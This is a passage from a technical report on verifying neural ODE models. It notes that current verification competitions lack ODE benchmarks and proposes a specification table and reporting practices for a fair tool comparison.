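Competitions could answer many of these questions, but ARCH-COMP has no neural ODE plants, and VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, had no benchmark with an ODE layer up to 2025. VNN-COMP uses the ONNX file format, which has no standard operation for solving a differential equation.

The MNIST classifiers could still be used in VNN-COMP if an exporter replaced each linear ODE block with an affine layer. A nonlinear block would have to be exported as a fixed number of solver steps, and the verification result would apply only to those steps.

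For the tanh spiral, a fixed specification might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One public weight file, and a choice between the exact equation and a named solver with a fixed step |
| Inputs | x₁ from 1.8 to 2.2 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Horizon | 1 s and 10 s, as separate instances |
| Property | A safe set for the final state, and another for the whole run |
| Settings | One run on automatic or default settings, and one on settings that the tool's developers choose and publish |
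| Time | From loading the model to the verdict, including any flowpipe, for a first run and a repeat |
| Tightness | The width of each coordinate at fixed times, and the margin by which the property holds |
| Guarantee | Whether it covers solver error and rounding, or the confidence level if it is statistical |
| Hardware | One machine with a fixed number of threads |

Running each tool once with hand-tuned settings and once without hand-tuning would show what an expert can achieve and what a newcomer can expect. Althoff (2026) already advertises automatic parameter tuning in *CORA*, so CORA could be included in both runs. The time for a hand-tuned run should be reported with the number of discarded attempts, because a user with a new model would have to make similar attempts.

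Each instance would also need a version number. A wider range of cruise-control speeds could then be added as a new instance, with the old one kept for comparison with earlier results. The organisers should also publish the measurement scripts. Li and colleagues had to recompute their figures for three benchmarks after finding that their original script had averaged over only the last part of each run.
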